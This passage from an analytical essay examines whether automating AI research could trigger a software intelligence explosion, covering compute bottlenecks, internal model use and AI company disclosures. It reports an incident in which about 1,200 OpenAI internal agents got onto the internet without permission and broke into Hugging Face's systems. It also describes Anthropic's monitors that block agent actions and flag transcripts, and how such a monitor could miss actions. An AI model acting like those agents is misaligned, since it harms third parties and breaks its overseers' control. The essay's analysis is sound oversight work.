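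Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how strong it already is. They ask how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity. A 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index, so they calculate that each point must raise productivity by about 15% for progress to accelerate without more people or chips:

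1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 15%

By their rough estimate, the actual figure since the launch of coding agents is about 9%. That would give the loop about 60% of the strength it needs, though it seems to be getting stronger. The calculation depends on several uncertain inputs, including workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up.

### Whether experiments would run short of computing power

Millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to test their ideas. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. Its paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) nevertheless calls this shortage of computing power one of the strongest objections to the idea.

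Its strength depends on how easily researchers can make up for a lack of experiments by thinking harder. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, here between research labour and computing power. Suppose the two start out equally important, and a company gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips:

| Elasticity | Increase in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
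| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

Even an infinite number of researchers could only double the effort if the elasticity is 0.5, but there is no such limit if it is 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies' use of computing power per employee changed as wages changed relative to the price of computing. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make a software-only intelligence explosion plausible.

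A second model assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. It gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two models give different results because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest training runs grew so quickly that a single large experiment became more expensive.

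Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The study has only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, even though the second model is about that number. The first estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1, when they calculated computing prices another way.

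In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ho and Whitfill took a middle case with an elasticity of 1 and gave computing about two-thirds of the weight in research. Doubling the number of researchers then raises research effort by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). This cuts the effective returns to about a third of their original value, below the level needed for acceleration. The same cut would reduce the central estimates of r from 1.2–1.9 to roughly 0.4–0.6.

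Whitfill and Wu point out that more efficient algorithms don't let a company with fixed chips run more near-frontier experiments if those experiments must stay close to the size of the largest training run. A more efficient algorithm improves the experiment and the large run equally, so the common reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments doesn't apply in this case.

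The main point of dispute is therefore how much researchers can learn from small experiments. They can already predict some results of large training runs from much smaller ones. In the second model, the bottleneck would still occur if this ability stayed fixed. But if AI systems kept getting better at such predictions, they could learn more and more from the same chips. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell whether this is happening. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets, which would be much more informative than another analysis of old company data.

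Other bottlenecks could end an acceleration early. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: more AI research from each chip, and fewer tasks that only humans can do. Research requires every task to be done, so getting more work from each chip can't fully make up for a task AI can't do. The paper's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it can't settle the dispute over that bottleneck.

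Cunningham and colleagues also describe temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI finds a way to run one of them with a hundredth of what it used before. The total computing power needed falls only by about half, and further improvements to that stage barely reduce it. An outsider who saw a burst of progress couldn't tell from its speed alone whether it would last.

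They also raise the possibility of a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly improves at finding better algorithms but not at most other work. This could happen because algorithms are easy to test automatically, unlike business decisions. AI research could then speed up while GDP stayed on trend, even if companies released every model they built. A narrow acceleration might be less dangerous than a general one, but it would probably also make AI better at programming and parts of mathematics, and the progress could later spread to other skills.

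### What companies use before they release it

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so outsiders always see an older stage of AI progress. This delay matters more as progress speeds up. If a company uses each model privately for three months and progress becomes ten times faster, those three months will contain as much progress as two and a half years do now.

In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model already scored about seven points higher on the company's capability index than its best released model. If that index has the same scale as Epoch AI's public one, Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the gap corresponds to nearly a threefold increase in effective compute.

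Companies can also give their own researchers far more access to a model than any customer could buy. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. To grow that much, the share must have started at 1% or less, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how large it had become. OpenAI could have made this change within its research budget, without taking any chips away from customers.

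Accidents sometimes reveal what companies are doing internally. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public learned something about what unreleased systems could do only because those systems had attacked another company. Better security would make such accidents rarer, and outsiders have few other ways to learn about internal models.

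### Whether customers would notice

If a company moved a lot of computing power from serving customers to research, customers might be the first outsiders to notice. The rest of this section is inference from how markets generally work, not from any study of such a shift.

A sudden shift would be hard to hide. If a company took away half the chips that served its customers, it would have to ration the rest by slowing answers, lowering usage limits, raising prices or withdrawing free services. Software developers would notice within hours, because their products depend on the models. The effect on revenue would appear only in the next quarterly accounts, and only if the company published them.

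Rationing alone would be weak evidence, because ordinary shortages are common. Looking at prices and use together would help:

| Cause | Prices and limits | Customers' total use | What rivals see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge in demand | higher prices, tighter limits | rises | their own demand probably rises too |
| Chips arrive late | higher prices, tighter limits | stops growing | new customers, unless they have the same problem |
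| Company moves chips to research | higher prices, tighter limits | stops growing or falls | new customers |
| Customers prefer a rival | lower prices, looser limits | falls | new customers |

The hardest causes to tell apart are late chips and a shift to research. Satellite images and suppliers' accounts could help. If a company's data centres had opened on time but its customers still faced new limits, late chips would not explain the limits. The company might have moved chips to research, but it might also have rented them out, had technical problems, or started offering a model that needed more computing power for each answer.

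Revenue is less useful because higher prices can offset lower use. If a company served 20% fewer requests but charged 25% more for each, its revenue wouldn't change (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Competition limits how much it could raise prices, since customers can switch. But if they did, the drop in revenue would look like a loss of market share.

A gradual shift would be much easier to hide, especially at a fast-growing company. Suppose a company divides its chips equally between customers and research, and its total computing power grows fourfold a year. If it gives all the new chips to research, research computing triples in six months while customers keep everything they had. More efficient software could let the customers' share of chips serve more people, so revenue might keep rising. An outsider would see slower growth, which could just as well mean that demand was weakening.

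The company might not need to divert much computing capacity from customers. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that 5% of OpenAI's capacity to generate tokens could support a million automated researchers. Customers probably wouldn't notice such a small reduction, and the company could avoid even this reduction by using chips that would otherwise sit idle at night.

How visible an acceleration would be therefore depends partly on how much AI research relies on large experiments, which is disputed. If automated researchers can make progress mainly by thinking and running small tests, a company could accelerate without much extra computing power, and its customers and suppliers would notice little. If they need many large experiments, the company would have to buy or rent more chips, or divert chips from serving customers. That would make a fast acceleration less likely, but easier for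 outsiders to see.

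## What disclosures from AI companies would add

An AI company that moved chips from serving customers to research would see the change in its own records the same day. It also knows how much of its research AI is doing and how capable its unreleased models are. Outsiders have to infer all this, usually late. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls increasingly automated AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise, though experts disagree about how likely that is.

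Companies began to fill some of these gaps in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI published figures about its own research on 6 September, and Anthropic published three measurements on 17 September. Both later published their pretraining loss. Kaplan notes that companies rarely share this kind of data.

### Anthropic's three measurements

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

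The first measurement uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the whole task on its own. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. In August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

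To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level.

No payroll or revenue series could show an early movement like this rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. The rise doesn't establish how much research sped up, though. If the 26% had taken no time and everything else had gone at its old pace, research would have been about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people still have to check what Claude does. Claude also graded its own contribution, which is a reason for some caution about the figure.

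A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, raises the more basic objection that the share of work done by AI doesn't reflect how AI changes what work a company does. If building charts and running minor tests take almost no effort with Claude, staff will ask for many more of them. AI's share of the work could then rise a lot without the important research going any faster.

The second measurement is about how AI companies control their agents. Around 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL. An automatic system checks each action before an agent carries it out. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts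 a week for further checks. People review the 50 or so most urgent.

Growth in the number of agents could be a useful early signal that a company is handing its research over to them. The blocking rate is harder to interpret. It could fall because agents are behaving better, because they have moved to safer tasks, or because the system is missing more of the actions it should block.

For the third measurement, Anthropic looked at one week in July. About 6% of its research computing went to safety, or 12% of the computing used for research done by AI. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted work that helped both safety and capability as capability work. It adds that safety research often needs less computing, so the share doesn't measure overall effort. For someone watching for a crunch, the split between research and customers would be more useful than the split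 between safety and everything else.

### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks from staff that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) makes clear that the estimate is based on work researchers chose to delegate, so it doesn't cover a random sample of everything they do. A person or a model also has to judge how long a person would have needed and whether the agent finished without help. If those judgements are sound, the agents' time horizon on this work is around three hours, far below the 27 hours that public models reach on METR's checkable tasks.

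A success rate that doubles in seven months can be a misleading early signal, because the rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Suppose they delegate 50 easy tasks, of which agents complete 70%, and 50 hard ones, of which agents complete 10%. The overall rate is 40%. If researchers learn to keep half of the hard tasks for themselves, the rate rises to 50% with the same agents. Now suppose the agents improve to 80% and 20%, which impresses researchers enough that they delegate 150 hard tasks. The rate falls to 35%, even though the agents have become better at both kinds of task. OpenAI could avoid this problem by testing each new model on the same set of real tasks.

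The average also combines very different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. If research depends on every part getting done, the categories where agents do worst may be the most useful to track.

OpenAI also measures how much its staff use AI. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. A company that spends more on AI than on its researchers' salaries has clearly changed how it works. However, OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than its list prices, and some of the use may be wasteful.

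The September report in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures how long agents run, not what they discover. An agent that spent all night repeating a failed experiment would still raise the figure. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks.

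### From busier agents to faster progress

None of these figures directly measures how much AI speeds up AI progress, and people who accept the same data can disagree widely about that. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress by making staff more productive would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this estimate. If the observed gain were fourfold, the estimate would imply that doubling the pace takes a gain of about 40-fold, but Redwood guesses that making each researcher five times as fast would be enough.

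METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a survey of how employees used its models provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, partly because of evidence from outside the report. It asked Anthropic to publish more leading indicators.

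Figures on computing would help to separate the causes of an acceleration. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that more productive researchers would have given Anthropic a reason to buy more computing power for experiments, and that this extra computing deserves part of the credit. Tadepalli uses this formula:

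software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling effective labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, doubling research compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. With the extra computing included, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. The split matters for forecasting because progress that depends heavily on extra computing should slow when the supply of chips does. You's estimate covers Anthropic's total spending on computing, but only the company knows exactly how much goes to research.

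### Audited accounts of computing

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed that companies regularly publish how they divide their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. The main aim is to let rivals and the public verify a company's promise to slow down, but the same data would show whether a company was speeding up.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how it would work. A company would first log every job on its chips, recording how many chip-hours it used, which type of chip, who or what started it, and details such as the model or the code and data involved. It would convert the chip-hours to a common unit such as H100 equivalents, classify each job with a mixture of AI and human judgement, and estimate how much capacity was idle. This is an invented example of the result:

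| Use | Share of computing |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results that feed into training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The company might publish such a breakdown every two weeks, along with its method, its estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research. Dean and Larsen want penalties for misreporting. They suggest putting the disclosures first in the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's SB 53, then in financial reports or under a dedicated regulation.

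The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This clearly covers training stronger models, experiments with algorithms and data, and the internal use of AI for either. But they acknowledge that their definition isn't precise and that there are many edge cases. A tool that shows why a model makes mistakes, for example, could help researchers correct dangerous behaviour or build a better product. If such mixed work took up 10% of a company's computing, reclassifying it would change the reported share by ten percentage points, even if the company's use of computing stayed the same.

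For detecting a crunch, a consistent definition matters more than a perfect one. If the share of computing power used for capabilities research rose from 40% to 60% in three months under the same definition, outsiders would learn of a shift that satellite images and revenue can't show. When customers face tighter usage limits, the disclosure would also help outsiders tell whether the cause is late chips or a shift to research. But if AI made research faster without using more computing power, the shares might not change.

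Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their proposal is robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. In the post announcing the proposal, they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Embedded evaluators work inside a company and can examine evidence that it would never publish. Anthropic gave six METR employees this access in October 2026, according to its announcement *An update on independent evaluators*. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

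Older arrangements gave evaluators less. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release mainly on information that Anthropic supplied. The table compares four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What evaluators see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and ten working days with the model | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft |
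| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | a private risk report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | roughly what an employee sees | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Assessors embedded at OpenAI | what falls within an agreed scope | assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

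The study of research speed made public METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the estimate the same day. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts can't offer their own.

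Evaluators can also disagree publicly with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That is a much more useful warning than a company's assurance that its models are safe. But the review came out nearly four months after 15 July, and the time horizon METR measures for AI models roughly doubles in that time.

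### What governments can ask for

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. It doesn't require them to report how much of their research is done by AI or how much computing that research uses.

The US government has mostly asked for access to finished models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. This could reveal a model's dangerous abilities before the public can use it, but the company may already have been using it for research for months. The public may also learn little from the arrangement, as The Information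 reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Governments could ask for continuous access instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of AI development. Amodei adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. But companies can refuse steps that are only encouraged, and those that most need watching may be the most likely to refuse.

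In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further and shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits over harm. But he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, which is a reason not to rely on other companies copying them.

### Whether to rely on them

Disclosures are useful because they measure the part of the chain that outsiders can't see, and can do so within weeks. A government that knew the share of research done by AI, the computing power behind it and the abilities of the best internal model would have little need to guess from job figures or bond yields. Computing power is also fairly easy to check. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI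 research. An auditor could compare a company's reported total with its chip purchases and data centres.

The first objection to relying on company disclosures is commercial secrecy. The facts the public would learn most from about an acceleration in AI progress are often the ones that would help a competitor reproduce it, so companies may redact more as the evidence becomes more important. A government could receive those facts in confidence, but then the public would have to trust the government.

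Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic may want to publish a high figure for AI-led research because it would impress investors and support its chief executive's call for a slowdown. Its 6% figure for safety comes from a single week. Comparing companies is even harder, because OpenAI reports how often agents complete delegated tasks, while Anthropic reports how much work Claude leads. Anthropic acknowledges that comparisons would need common methods and independent checks.

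Making a measure more important can also make it less reliable, a problem known as Goodhart's law. At present, little depends on whether Anthropic says Claude led a task or collaborated on it. If a law restricted companies once AI led half of their research, they would have a reason to argue over every borderline task, and staff might keep a person nominally in charge. Dean and Larsen think computing figures could become less reliable in the same way, even if no one deliberately deceives.

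I think these objections are good reasons to distrust a single figure from a single company, but weaker reasons to ignore a change in a series that keeps the same definitions and that outsiders can inspect. They are also a reason to agree on definitions and publication dates now, while the figures are less sensitive. If a company has promised to report every two weeks, a missed report is a warning, whereas silence from a company that publishes only when it likes is hard to interpret.
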